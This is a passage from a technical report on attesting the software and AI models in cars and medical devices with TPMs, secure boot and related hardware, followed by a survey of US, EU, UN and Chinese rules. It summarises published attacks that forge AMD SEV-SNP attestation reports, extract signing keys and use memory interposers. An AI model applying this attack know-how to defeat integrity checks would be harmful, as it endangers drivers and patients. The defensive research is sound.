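Sokolov's experiment is a small test of the swapped-model case. He ran it on one workstation with a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated start-up extended four registers, the last with a labelled hash in place of the hash of a real model file. He also wrote a mock record of an AI agent's action and its outcome. He then put a hash of that outcome, combined with a new random number, into the extra data of a quote.

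The first of his four tests used the expected state and passed. In the second, he changed the value that represented the model, and the verifier reported a mismatch although the signature was valid. In the third, he answered a new challenge with an old quote, and the verifier treated the quote as expired. In the fourth, he attached a false outcome to a valid quote, and the signature check failed.

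The results show that ordinary TPM commands are enough for such a scheme. Sokolov acknowledges that they are weak evidence of its security, because a software TPM has no hardware to protect its keys. His verifier also skipped the check on the TPM maker's certificate, and no AI model ran in the test. The scheme itself is vulnerable if an attacker takes over the agent's software after it starts. The quote ties an outcome only to the software that started, so the compromised software can get a valid quote for an invented outcome.

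Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, closed this gap on a microcontroller. Their board's processor has a protected area, which ordinary software cannot read or change, and a short program there controls the signing key. When a request arrives, the protected program goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the request comes from an authorised user and carries a new counter value.
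2. It switches off interrupts, the signals by which other software could break in.
3. It lets the model code run. This code reads the sensor itself and classifies the picture straight away.
4. It signs the code, the model's identifier, the counter and the answer together.

If the code stops early, it produces no signature. The verifier can check the result without seeing the picture, which helps keep a patient's data private. The model's private layers stay encrypted in storage, and its maker can make the model harder to copy through repeated queries by limiting how many answers each user gets.

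The test used an image classifier of about 76 KB. One answer took 1,161.76 milliseconds with the protection and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of less than 0.1%. The signature added another 230 milliseconds, or about 20%. A product could avoid most of that delay by requesting proof only for answers that matter. The trusted code came to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the whole classifier had run in the protected area. Attempts to read the protected memory, repeat an old request, exceed the limit or substitute another model all failed.

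Two features limit its use in safety-critical products. With interrupts off, the single-core chip does nothing else for more than a second, during which a motor controller could not react to an emergency stop. Kiri and colleagues also exclude side channels and fault injection, though they cite a 2023 paper on defeating the glitching protections of this kind of chip. The attacker they consider can read the storage and control the ordinary software, but the owners and laboratories in the earlier sections could do more.

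As with ordinary attestation, an interposer on the camera cable could still feed the genuine model a false picture.

### Forged reports from genuine AMD chips

Cloud companies rely on attestation more heavily than carmakers do, and researchers have attacked cloud attestation more intensively. AMD's SEV-SNP technology lets its server processors run a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents, in encrypted memory that the cloud company should not be able to read. A security processor inside the chip measures the software the virtual machine starts with and signs a report for the customer. AMD certifies the signing key.

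In 2026 several teams obtained false reports that carried valid signatures. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes an attack on AMD's current Zen 5 generation that uses software alone. The attacker controls the server's operating software and the motherboard's firmware, both of which AMD's design assumes to be hostile. The researchers misdirected some of the security processor's memory traffic while it was setting up its protections, so the protections never took effect. They then started an altered virtual machine, and every time the chip reported the measurement of the genuine one.

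In a second test they left the report accurate but switched on a debugging mode after the customer had checked it. The host could then read and change all of the virtual machine's memory. Switching the mode on took 1.6 milliseconds on average, and the customer could not notice because the report covered only the state at start-up.

AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and has since published firmware updates, including some for two earlier generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Related attacks followed, and XCA, the site where the researchers collect them, attributes the whole family to the security processor relying on the chip's internal connections to deliver its data, even though software that AMD treats as untrusted can reconfigure those connections. A later attack, XCA's *Mior*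 (2026), also forges valid reports with software alone. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the signing key on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version. Put simply, the chip hashes the secret 255 − *v* times for version *v*. Someone with the value for version 7 can hash it once to get the value for version 6, but cannot work backwards to version 8. This should prevent an attacker who breaks old firmware from signing as new firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the starting secret, again without touching the hardware, and could then sign reports for any version.

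AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. This is not convincing, because AMD's versioned keys were supposed to protect customers when old firmware has a known flaw and the customer requires a newer version. The flaw used in the attack is in a program permanently built into the chip, so an update cannot remove it from processors already in use.

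These chips are not used in cars or scanners, but a verifier that checks a TPM relies on a manufacturer's certificate in the same way. It can check that the signature is correct under a trusted root, but it has no second source of evidence. Newer AMD reports list which fixes are active, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), so a customer can refuse a chip that lacks one. That helps against flaws like Fabricked, but not once the secret has leaked, because the attacker can forge that field too. The verifier's last resort is to reject all the compromised chips, and a carmaker that did so with one generation of TPMs would cut off every honest owner who had one.

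The damage from one stolen key depends on which keys the verifier accepts. If it accepts a key from any genuine chip the manufacturer made, an attacker can use one stolen key to fake the attestation of every tampered car. If it accepts only the key enrolled for each car, the attacker has to extract every key separately. With the method Jacob and colleagues used on AMD's firmware TPM, that takes two to three hours per car, so a workshop might manage three or four a day. Birkholz and colleagues recommend narrowing trust in this way where attackers may have physical possession of devices.

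Requiring signatures from two chips made by different manufacturers, such as a TPM and the main processor, protects against the theft of one key. It offers less protection against false measurements, since both chips may receive their measurements from the same start-up program. If that program is compromised, both will sign the same false value.

Chip makers' protections also aren't meant to resist some attacks that a device's owner could carry out. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an interposer, built for under $200, that makes a server's memory silently lose some of the data written to it. Researchers used it to take over protected virtual machines on Intel processors and forge their attestation, while the effects on AMD processors were more limited. Both companies responded that their technology isn't designed to stop attacks that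 require physical access. That exclusion is defensible for servers in a locked room, but not for a car that its owner can work on at home.

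## Building attestation into a vehicle or medical device

A manufacturer that adds attestation to a product has to decide what the product does when a check fails. A failed check shows only that something differs from the reference values. An attacker may have replaced the driving model, an update may have stopped halfway, or a workshop may have fitted a new camera.

*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, gives the verifier two options for a compromised device: blacklist it, or update or reset it. Both are easier to apply to a sensor on a factory network than to a machine that someone is relying on at that moment. A car or medical device has more choices, and the right one depends heavily on what it is doing.

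| Product | Refuse to start, or stop | Disable the AI function | Continue with an alert | Report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Safe, unless it strands the driver somewhere dangerous | Usually best, since a person can drive | Leaves a suspect model in control | Leaves a suspect model in control without warning the driver |
| Moving car | Dangerous | Right once the driver has taken over | Necessary until the driver takes over | Enough only for parts such as the music player |
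| Infusion pump in use | Dangerous, because the drug stops | Best if the pump can keep to the rate a nurse set | Acceptable while staff fetch another pump | Too slow if the fault could change a dose |
| Scanner | Acceptable between patients if the hospital has another | Usually best, since radiologists can read the pictures themselves | Risky if staff get used to the warning | Useful for later review, but suspect results still reach doctors |

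Disabling the AI function works well in every row because these products are still useful without it. Disabling it doesn't help if the mismatch is in the software that runs the pump's motor. A hospital can then swap the pump, but a patient at home may have no spare. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must be able to stop safely by itself.

Altered software might not switch itself off, so something else has to enforce the response. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions* describes a small security circuit for vehicle controllers that enforces it by locking keys. If the start-up program fails its check, the controller still runs but cannot use the keys that the manufacturer marked for protection. If those keys authenticate its messages, other units will reject what it sends. In an optional stricter mode, the controller refuses to start any software that fails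 the check. AUTOSAR warns that a glitch could defeat that refusal but does not require the circuit to resist one.

Sealing the steering key in the driving computer's TPM would likewise leave altered software unable to steer the car.

Any response to failed attestation that stops a product also gives an attacker a way to stop it. Someone alone with a drug pump for a minute may find it easier to corrupt one file than to change a dose unnoticed. Manufacturers therefore need responses that remain acceptable when someone triggers them on purpose.

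### Checks before and during use

A failed check is easier to act on at start-up than during operation because the product is usually already in a safe state. The car is standing still, or the patient is not yet connected to the pump. When a check fails during operation, the product first has to reach a safe state, and it may have to rely on the computer that just failed the check to do so.

*A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) splits the repair of a vehicle's control unit into two steps, rollback and reboot. Rollback restores the previous good firmware in storage, which the unit can do while the car is moving. The malicious copy keeps running in memory until the reboot, but rebooting a brake controller on the road could cause a crash.

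In one design, each unit checks its own firmware and rolls back by itself. Neighbouring units notice a failure because the failed unit can no longer produce a secret value at the expected time. They report it to the car's main computer, which chooses when to reboot the unit. On a test network of six Raspberry Pi computers, each step of the neighbours' check took less than 15 milliseconds and the rollback took 1.3 seconds.

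Dafoe and colleagues leave open how the main computer should decide that a reboot is safe. They suggest a highly automated car could drive to a safe place first, while other cars could ask the driver to pull over. Their design assumes that the protected area in each processor is secure, so it defends against malware better than against an owner with fault injection equipment.

A failure in the driving computer leaves less time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over. The suspect model shouldn't steer during those seconds, so the car needs a simple program with its own checked weights that can hold the lane and slow down.

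Some responses to a failed check can take effect in stages. *PDRIMA* (2025), a scheme for protected programs on Arm processors, repeats its hashes at set intervals. If a hash doesn't match, a policy determines whether PDRIMA blocks the program's next request or only raises an alert. An infusion pump could use such a policy to finish the current infusion at the set rate but refuse a new one.

### A thousand cars disabled for no reason

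Suppose a carmaker updates a million cars, and afterwards 0.1% report a value that is not on the verifier's list, even though their software has not been altered. If the carmaker responds by disabling driver assistance, 1,000 owners lose it unnecessarily. If ten other cars do have altered software and the check catches them all, only about 1% of the alarms are genuine. With an update every month, the carmaker would have 12,000 false alarms a year, and its staff would probably start clearing them without looking closely.

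Worse failure rates have happened. In 2023 the carmaker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong certificate, which disabled most infotainment features on about 3% of its consumer vehicles, Electrek reported. In a fleet of a million, that would be 30,000 cars. Attestation was not involved, but a wrong reference value could do similar damage. Rivian could repair the cars over the air, without workshop visits. A product that fails attestation should likewise still accept a signed update.

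Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the update is faulty. If the first 10,000 cars have a 0.1% failure rate, about ten of them will fail, which is enough to pause the release. A rarer problem can still go unnoticed. If it affects one car in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 10,000 shows it, and about 100 cars would fail across a fleet of one million.

The verifier can also distinguish likely causes of a mismatch. A value that matches last month's software suggests an interrupted update, so the car could stay in use for a few days unless that version has a dangerous flaw. An unknown hash for the driving model calls for a faster response than one for the radio software.

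Loosening the rules to reduce false alarms can let attacks through, and some systems already have both problems. *PRA-TLS* cites experiments on Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms and researchers found five ways for an attacker to avoid detection.

### Reference values after updates and repairs

The company that builds an update can publish the new reference values in a signed list, for which the Trusted Computing Group has a format called a Reference Integrity Manifest. The verifier has to accept the old values until every car has had a reasonable chance to install the update, and can then reject them. PDRIMA stores a minimum acceptable version beside each expected hash, which makes it simple to reject old versions.

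Scanners and hospital workstations are harder to attest because they often run a general-purpose operating system with its own security patches. If the hospital installs a patch before the scanner's manufacturer has listed it, the next check fails. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) proposes that a trusted organisation sign the files in each update so that a monitoring system can recognise the changes as legitimate. Whoever holds the signing key can approve any file, so the hospital has to trust that organisation as much as the scanner's manufacturer.

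Repairs create values unique to one machine. A new camera needs its own calibration, so no shared list can contain the hash of its calibration file. A workshop tool could sign the new file for that car, and the car could reject a signed calibration outside plausible limits. A replacement driving computer comes with a new TPM, which cannot open secrets sealed by the old one. The manufacturer has to enrol the new attestation key and send fresh copies of the sealed keys. It also has to revoke the old attestation key, or the discarded computer could still pass as part of the car.

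AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Security Overview* points out that if all vehicles share one message key, a workshop can swap control units freely, but a single leak exposes every vehicle. Giving each vehicle its own key limits the damage from a leak, but then only someone who can load the right key can replace a control unit.

In October, the Trusted Computing Group described a prototype that gives repairers limited access. The manufacturer's server issues a signed permission tied to a key on the repairer's phone, and the TPM in the car checks both before it unlocks a debugging interface. The check works offline, and the manufacturer can cancel old permissions by raising a counter in the TPM. The prototype used a Raspberry Pi and two phones instead of a car. An independent garage would still need the manufacturer to issue the permission.

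### Start-up time and lost connections

A vehicle's control units typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Dafoe and colleagues. A unit that hashes 20 MB a second would take 100 milliseconds to hash 2 MB of firmware, before checking the signature. Dafoe and colleagues describe several ways to save time, and some are much weaker than others against a physical attacker.

One proposal is to check the firmware when the car shuts down so that the next start is quick, but an owner or thief can then change the storage while the car is parked. Checking in the background after start-up detects such changes but lets unchecked software run briefly. AUTOSAR's security circuit has a mode that reduces this risk by keeping protected keys locked until the background check has passed.

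Dafoe and colleagues check a random part of the firmware each time. Suppose the firmware has 1,000 blocks and each check covers 50. If an attacker has changed 20 blocks, one check has about a 64% chance of finding a change, and five checks have about a 99% chance. If the attacker has changed only one block, each check has a 5% chance, so detection takes 20 checks on average. Random checks therefore work reasonably well against bulky malware but poorly against an attack that changes one weight.

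A car can move before all its checks have finished. The brakes and steering can start after a short check of their own, and driver assistance can become available a few seconds later, after the computer hashes the model.

A remote verdict also needs a connection, which may be missing when a car is parked underground or a hospital network fails. Sealing works offline, so it is a better basis for start-up. For features that need a remote verdict, the manufacturer can allow a grace period. A one-day period would cut off an honest owner after a weekend in a garage with no signal, but a 30-day period would let an owner disconnect the antenna and use an altered model for a month. Measuring the period in start-ups, with a TPM counter that the owner cannot reset, would at least prevent the owner from extending it by changing the clock.

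Basic functions should not depend on a remote verdict. When the headset maker switched off its activation servers, its customers' devices no longer worked properly. A ventilator or car could also outlive its manufacturer's servers.

### Ten to twenty years of service

Cars last 12 to 15 years on average, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Member Infineon Announces First TPM for Auto Security*, and some medical equipment lasts as long. Keys, certificates and algorithms must last that long too, or the manufacturer needs a way to replace them.

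PCs provided an example this June, when the Secure Boot certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 began to expire. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a device without the replacements will still start and work normally, but needs them to stay protected against new threats to the start-up process. Microsoft chose continued operation over strict enforcement, which seems right for computers that may be running a clinic. Arrow's *Secure Boot Certificates Expire in June 2026* notes that many dedicated-purpose Windows devices never had Secure Boot enabled. Manufacturers that did enable it, including on medical and transport equipment, have to manage the move to new certificates.

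Moving to TPMs with quantum-resistant keys will be a larger change. Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) sets out what a maker has to provide to use either of the two labels for such TPMs:

- A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the group's profile for PCs, which adds the new algorithms ML-KEM, for exchanging secrets, and ML-DSA, for signatures.
- A "PQC-upgradable" TPM must have an update process that itself resists quantum attacks, since an attacker could otherwise forge the update.

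The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata V1 for PTP 1.07* clarifies that supporting only the weakest of ML-DSA's three strengths is not enough. In August the group was still updating its certification programme, so a buyer could ask for evidence of compliance but not for a certificate. Even if the TPM meets the ML-DSA requirement, an attacker with a quantum computer could still forge the firmware signature if the main chip has an older type of public key fixed in its start-up program.

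The new signatures are also long. A middle-strength ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type. It would fill more than 400 messages on a classic CAN bus instead of eight, so a car should send its quotes over a faster network. The shared-key codes that protect ordinary CAN messages are less of a problem, since AUTOSAR considers longer keys an obvious remedy for them. AUTOSAR also expects even the simplest systems that use cryptography to need updates during their lives, and warns that the only alternative to remote updates is an expensive recall.

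### Choosing the security hardware

A TPM is one of several ways to protect keys and check software, and a car will usually need more than one.

| Hardware | Main strength | Main weakness against someone who has the device | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | Standard quotes, sealing and counters on a hardened chip | Exposed wires | Driving computers, scanners |
| Firmware TPM | The same functions without another chip | Faults in the main processor | Equipment that stays in controlled rooms |
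| Security module in a vehicle controller | Fast checks and message codes, with no exposed wires | Protection varies between chips | Brakes, steering, network gateways |
| DICE | Identity and attestation at almost no hardware cost | The secret sits in an ordinary chip | Cameras, glucose sensors, accelerators |
| Secure element | Strong protection for a few keys | Doesn't record which software started | Digital car keys, pairing a sensor with a pump |
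| Trusted area of the main chip | Enough speed and memory to handle a model | Fault injection into the main chip | Decrypting and running the model |

The European research project EVITA defined three levels of security module for vehicles. The full level has hardware for public-key signatures and suits communication with other cars and roadside equipment. The medium level suits ordinary control units that exchange authenticated messages. The light level offers mainly shared-key encryption and fits sensors and actuators. Unlike a TPM, these modules can be designed to hold their controllers in reset after a failed check. But their reports may follow the chipmaker's own format, which means more work for a verifier that handles modules from several chipmakers.

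The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard, needs no separate chip. At each reset, the device combines its unique secret with a hash of the first program it will run. It gives the result to that program and blocks access to the original secret until the next reset. The program derives its keys from the result, so altered firmware gets different keys and cannot pass as the original. The Trusted Computing Group (2023) puts the hardware cost near zero, which matters for a disposable glucose sensor. A legitimate change to the first program also changes the keys, so manufacturers have a reason to keep that program small and rarely update it.

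TPMs do not yet suit the smallest devices well. Trusted Computing Group's *The path toward an interoperable TPM Profile for IoT* (2026) acknowledges that the usual scheme for assigning measurements to registers was designed for PCs and doesn't work as well on small devices. The group is considering separate measurements for sensor firmware and calibration, which would help with the replaced camera. It began work on a simpler profile in 2025 under a four-year plan, so a product designed now cannot rely on that profile.

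For a driving computer that its owner can open, a reasonable combination is a discrete TPM with encrypted sessions for the car's identity, a trusted area of the main chip for the weights, and security modules in the brake and steering controllers. For an insulin pump, a controller with DICE and a secure element is probably a better choice than a TPM, because the pump has little space and battery power.

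### Where TPMs are already in use

TPMs are standard in PCs, but there is little evidence of their use in finished cars and medical devices. In 2015 a Toyota research company and Fujitsu demonstrated a TPM for vehicle control units, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Announces Solutions for Secure Automobile Data and Operations*. The group published a TPM profile for vehicles the same year, covering proof of a unit's identity, reports on its software, and remote maintenance. Infineon later announced its first TPM for cars, with firmware that the manufacturer can update remotely.

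Eleven years after that demonstration, the group's vehicle committee, which includes Toyota, Infineon and STMicroelectronics, is still working on a proof of concept for a vehicle trust anchor. The group notes that cars may rely on secure elements and security modules instead of TPMs.

The best-documented TPM in a production car is the firmware TPM in Tesla's infotainment computer, and the account comes from the Berlin researchers who extracted its keys. Tesla's use of it shows that a carmaker found the functions useful enough to ship. Scanners and workstations built on PC hardware may well have a TPM on the board already, but their software may not use it, and nobody may be checking its quotes.

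### What no security chip replaces

Chipmakers and repairers use debug ports to read and control a processor, so an open port can undo every other protection. The manufacturer can close the port permanently or require a different key for every unit. AUTOSAR's security circuit can lock marked keys while a debugger is attached. It also requires authentication and erases almost everything it stores before opening its internal circuits for fault analysis, so a laboratory can investigate a broken controller without learning the car's keys.

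Tamper sensors detect that someone has opened the case. A switch, a light sensor or a fine mesh of wires can trigger a circuit that erases keys, but the circuit needs power for the product's whole life, even when the product is switched off. An attacker who knows the design may also disable the switch, as the class at Black Hat taught. If a pothole or a battery change set off the circuit, erasing the keys would disable an honest owner's car, and a false alarm in a pump could interrupt treatment. Recording the opening and requiring a service check before the next use is usually better.

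A seal can reveal tampering but not prevent it, so it helps only if someone inspects it. Hospital technicians can check the seals on pumps returning from a ward, and buyers can check them on delivery. A seal on a car's computer does little when the owner opens the case, although it may help in a warranty dispute.

A separate safety controller limits what the AI can command. It needs its own processor, memory and power supply, and the AI computer must not be able to update it. Its program can be small and rarely updated, so the product can check all of it at start-up with few false alarms. If the AI computer fails attestation, the controller can stop accepting its commands.

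Commands within the limits can still cause harm. Suppose the controller in a car allows a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s², which feels like a firm bend. A car travelling straight ahead could move sideways by a lane width of 3.5 metres in 1.5 seconds. Lowering the limit to 1 m/s² extends that to 2.6 seconds, which gives the driver more time to react but prevents the car from swerving sharply to avoid a child. The controller therefore also needs an independent way to sense the road, such as its own radar.

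An insulin pump has the same problem. Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. A limit of two extra units an hour would let a corrupted algorithm deliver enough insulin in three hours to lower glucose by 15 mmol/L, which could kill the patient. A limit of half a unit an hour reduces that drop to about 3.8 mmol/L but is too low to cover a meal. The controller can apply the lower limit by default and require the patient to confirm a larger dose with a button wired directly to the controller, so that altered software on the AI computer cannot fake the confirmation.

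## What regulators and standards require

The United States, the EU and China do not require carmakers or medical device companies to fit a TPM or use remote attestation. Most of their rules tell makers to assess their own risks and take proportionate measures, but they differ on whether the assessment must cover attackers who can open the product. The main texts are section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act with the FDA's guidance on it, UN Regulation 155 for vehicles, the industry standard ISO/SAE 21434, China's standard GB 44495-2024 and three EU laws.

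| Rule | Binding? | Must the maker plan for physical access? | Must it use a hardware root of trust or attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B (medical devices) | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| FDA guidance | No | Partly, through advice on ports, seals and keys | No, but it recommends hardware-based security "when possible" |
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicles) | Yes, where countries apply it | Yes, as part of the risk assessment | No |
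| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicles) | No | Yes, but the maker rates how feasible the attack is | No |
| China's GB 44495-2024 (vehicles) | Yes | Partly | A protected root of trust for the update system, but no attestation |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Unauthorised access in general | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From August 2028 for AI in medical devices | Attacks by "unauthorised third parties" | No |
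| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 2027, but not for cars or medical devices | Depends on foreseeable use | No |

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, has applied to new submissions since March 2023. The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, and release updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws. The section doesn't mention physical attackers or security hardware, though the FDA may add requirements by regulation.

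The law covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026) counts a device with a USB or serial port as able to connect to the internet, even if only technicians use the port. A pump with a service port and no network connection therefore falls under the law.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a maker may meet the legal requirements in another way. But reviewers use the guidance to judge submissions and can keep a device off the market if its security is inadequate, so a maker needs a good reason to ignore a recommendation.

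The FDA tells makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It does not tell them to assume that an attacker has the device on a bench. Several recommendations in Appendix 1 nevertheless make most sense with such a person in mind:

- Makers should disable test and debug ports, or restrict access to them, before delivery.
- They should put tamper-evident seals on the case and on sensitive ports.
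- Breaking into one device completely should not reveal the keys of others, so makers should avoid storing a master key on each device.

For code integrity, FDA guidance recommends hardware-based security where possible. The device should check signatures on firmware and updates, including their version numbers, and should validate software and configuration before running them. This amounts to secure boot, although the guidance does not use that term or mention TPMs or remote attestation. It names trusted areas of the main chip as one way to limit the damage from a successful attack.

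The appendix also recommends checking the integrity of code while it runs. AI weights are data, so they fall under separate, more general advice to protect the data that a device's safety depends on. A maker could fully follow the advice on checking code and still miss the kind of damage that pulses caused in the robot arm's memory.

Changes to AI models may also receive less scrutiny. The FDA asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it puts algorithm changes in this category if the software's structure and connections stay the same. New weights would presumably qualify. The lighter requirement seems reasonable for a retrained model, as long as the device already checks the weights properly.

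### Vehicles under UN Regulation 155

In countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a government authority must approve the cybersecurity of each vehicle type before the maker can sell it. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but some countries outside Europe, such as Japan, also apply it. It has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The United States has no equivalent, since carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

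The carmaker first needs a certificate for its security management, which lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type it then carries out a risk assessment that considers every threat in the regulation's Annex 5. If it leaves one out, the authority must refuse approval. Many of these threats involve physical access:

| Threat in Annex 5 | What the regulation requires in response |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a device in the diagnostic port to change how the car behaves | Security controls on external interfaces |
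| Someone extracts cryptographic keys | Controls on key storage, for example security modules |
| Debug ports or developer passwords remain after development | Good development practice and adequate testing |
| Someone sends malicious messages on the CAN bus | The maker "should" consider ways to detect them |
| Someone adds hardware between components or replaces a sensor | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

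A carmaker must therefore include physical attacks in its assessment, but it has much more freedom in how it addresses them. The regulation mentions security modules only as an example and does not require attestation.

The CAN bus entry is especially weak. A car must verify messages that reach it from outside, but the maker only has to consider detecting malicious messages on the car's internal wiring. Under that entry, a carmaker could win approval without the message authentication that would stop modules like those in the Korean prosecutions.

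The authority tests a sample of the maker's documented measures, focusing on the risks that the maker itself rated as high. An attack that the maker rated as very unlikely will probably get little testing.

The regulation is stronger on what happens after sale. The maker must monitor its vehicles for attacks, keep data that helps investigators analyse them, and report to the authority at least once a year. These duties last until no vehicle of that type is still in use, which could take decades. Tesla's remote detection of FSD modules is the kind of monitoring the regulation calls for.

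Vehicle makers cannot simply close the diagnostic port, because European law gives independent repairers access to diagnostic information. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699*, published in June 2026, updates those rules and sets requirements for secure access.

### Rating a fault attack under ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method for assessing risk. Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard.

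Under the standard, the maker works out how an attack could cause harm, rates how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, and combines the two ratings into a risk value. One way to rate feasibility is to assign points for five things the attacker needs, with more points meaning a harder attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

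Suppose an attacker uses a voltage glitch to run altered software on a car's driving computer, and has to take the computer out of the car to do it. In the first two columns below, the attacker can build on published research into a similar chip. In the third, someone has published the whole method for this car.

| | Stranger with a parked car | Owner | Owner with a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
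| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **27** | **17** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Medium** | **High** |

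The owner needs the same skill and equipment as the stranger but has unlimited access to the car, which alone raises the rating from very low to medium. If altered driving software could kill someone, the impact is severe. The standard's example matrix then gives risk values of 2, 4 and 5 for the three columns, on a scale from 1 to 5. A maker might accept a risk of 2 and spend money to reduce a risk of 4.

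These totals depend heavily on judgement. An attack that takes between one and six months, as the Berlin team's preparation for Hardware 3 did, scores 17 points for time instead of 4, so the owner's total rises from 17 to 30 and the feasibility falls back to very low. A carmaker could give that rating in good faith while designing the car. Once someone publishes the method, the same attack rates as high, but the chips are already in cars. A carmaker would do better to rate the attack by how feasible it will probably be ten years after launch.

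The standard also allows two other rating methods, and neither depends on who the attacker is. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the product, and its example scale rates every physical attack as very low.

The other uses the exploitability formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. It multiplies 8.22 by four factors, of which the first is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for a physical one. Even if the physical attack is as easy as possible in every other respect, the result is

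8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

The example scale rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. The same attack over a network would score 3.89, the highest possible value. With either method, a carmaker can list every physical threat in Annex 5, rate them all very low, and still follow the standard's examples.

### China's mandatory standard

China's market regulator, SAMR, published *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is mandatory for cars, buses and lorries, and for trailers with an electronic control unit. Like Regulation 155, it requires the maker to have a security management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and to keep its risk assessment up to date. It also covers updates through a diagnostic or USB port, so it addresses some attacks by people with physical access to the vehicle.

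Its rules on start-up checks go further than the UN regulation's. Makers must protect the root of trust, start-up program and firmware of the car's update system against tampering, or prevent the system from starting normally after tampering. That is close to a requirement for secure boot. It applies to the update system but not to the driving model, and does not specify a type of chip. A maker could apparently comply by using the arrangement that the Berlin team defeated in Tesla's computer.

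China's voluntary standards are more specific about hardware. GB/T 40861, which the mandatory standard refers to, includes both TPMs and trusted cryptography modules, China's own counterpart, in its list of abbreviations, according to a translation by Code of China (2021). Another voluntary standard, *GB/T 40857-2021 Technical requirements and test methods for cybersecurity of vehicle gateway*, defines a root of trust as a module that measures integrity and stores data securely (translation by Code of China, 2021). SESEC's *Three National Standards for Automotive Cybersecurity and Data Protection Proposed* describes a further proposal with requirements and test methods for car chips that have hardware-based protection. If China made that proposal mandatory, it would have much more detailed hardware rules for cars than Europe.

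### The European Union

**Medical devices.** The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to protect devices "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. It does not limit this to access over a network, so physical access counts too. Makers must also develop software according to the state of the art, including information security. A notified body, a private organisation that assesses higher-risk devices, could use the state-of-the-art requirement to ask why a new device has no secure boot, but the regulation names no particular measure.

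Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, but not attacks on hardware. Altering a system's weights would still change its outputs, so physical tampering by a thief or a supplier seems to fall within the article. Tampering by the owner may not, because the owner is arguably not a third party.

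Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027, but an amendment agreed by the European Parliament and the Council in May 2026 moves the date to 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the Commission has to take it into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way.

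The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices and diagnostic tests that fall under the EU's regulations for them. It also excludes cars, vans, buses, lorries and trailers, and the parts covered by the vehicle safety regulation. It would normally cover a robot arm or a pavement delivery robot.

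The maker must assess risks based on the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, and must limit its attack surface, including external interfaces. It must also protect programs and data against changes "not authorised by the user". This protects the owner from other people but does not require the maker to stop the owner from changing the product. For a home robot, that is probably the right balance. Even if cars were covered, the rule would not require makers to block the modules that unlock Tesla's FSD.

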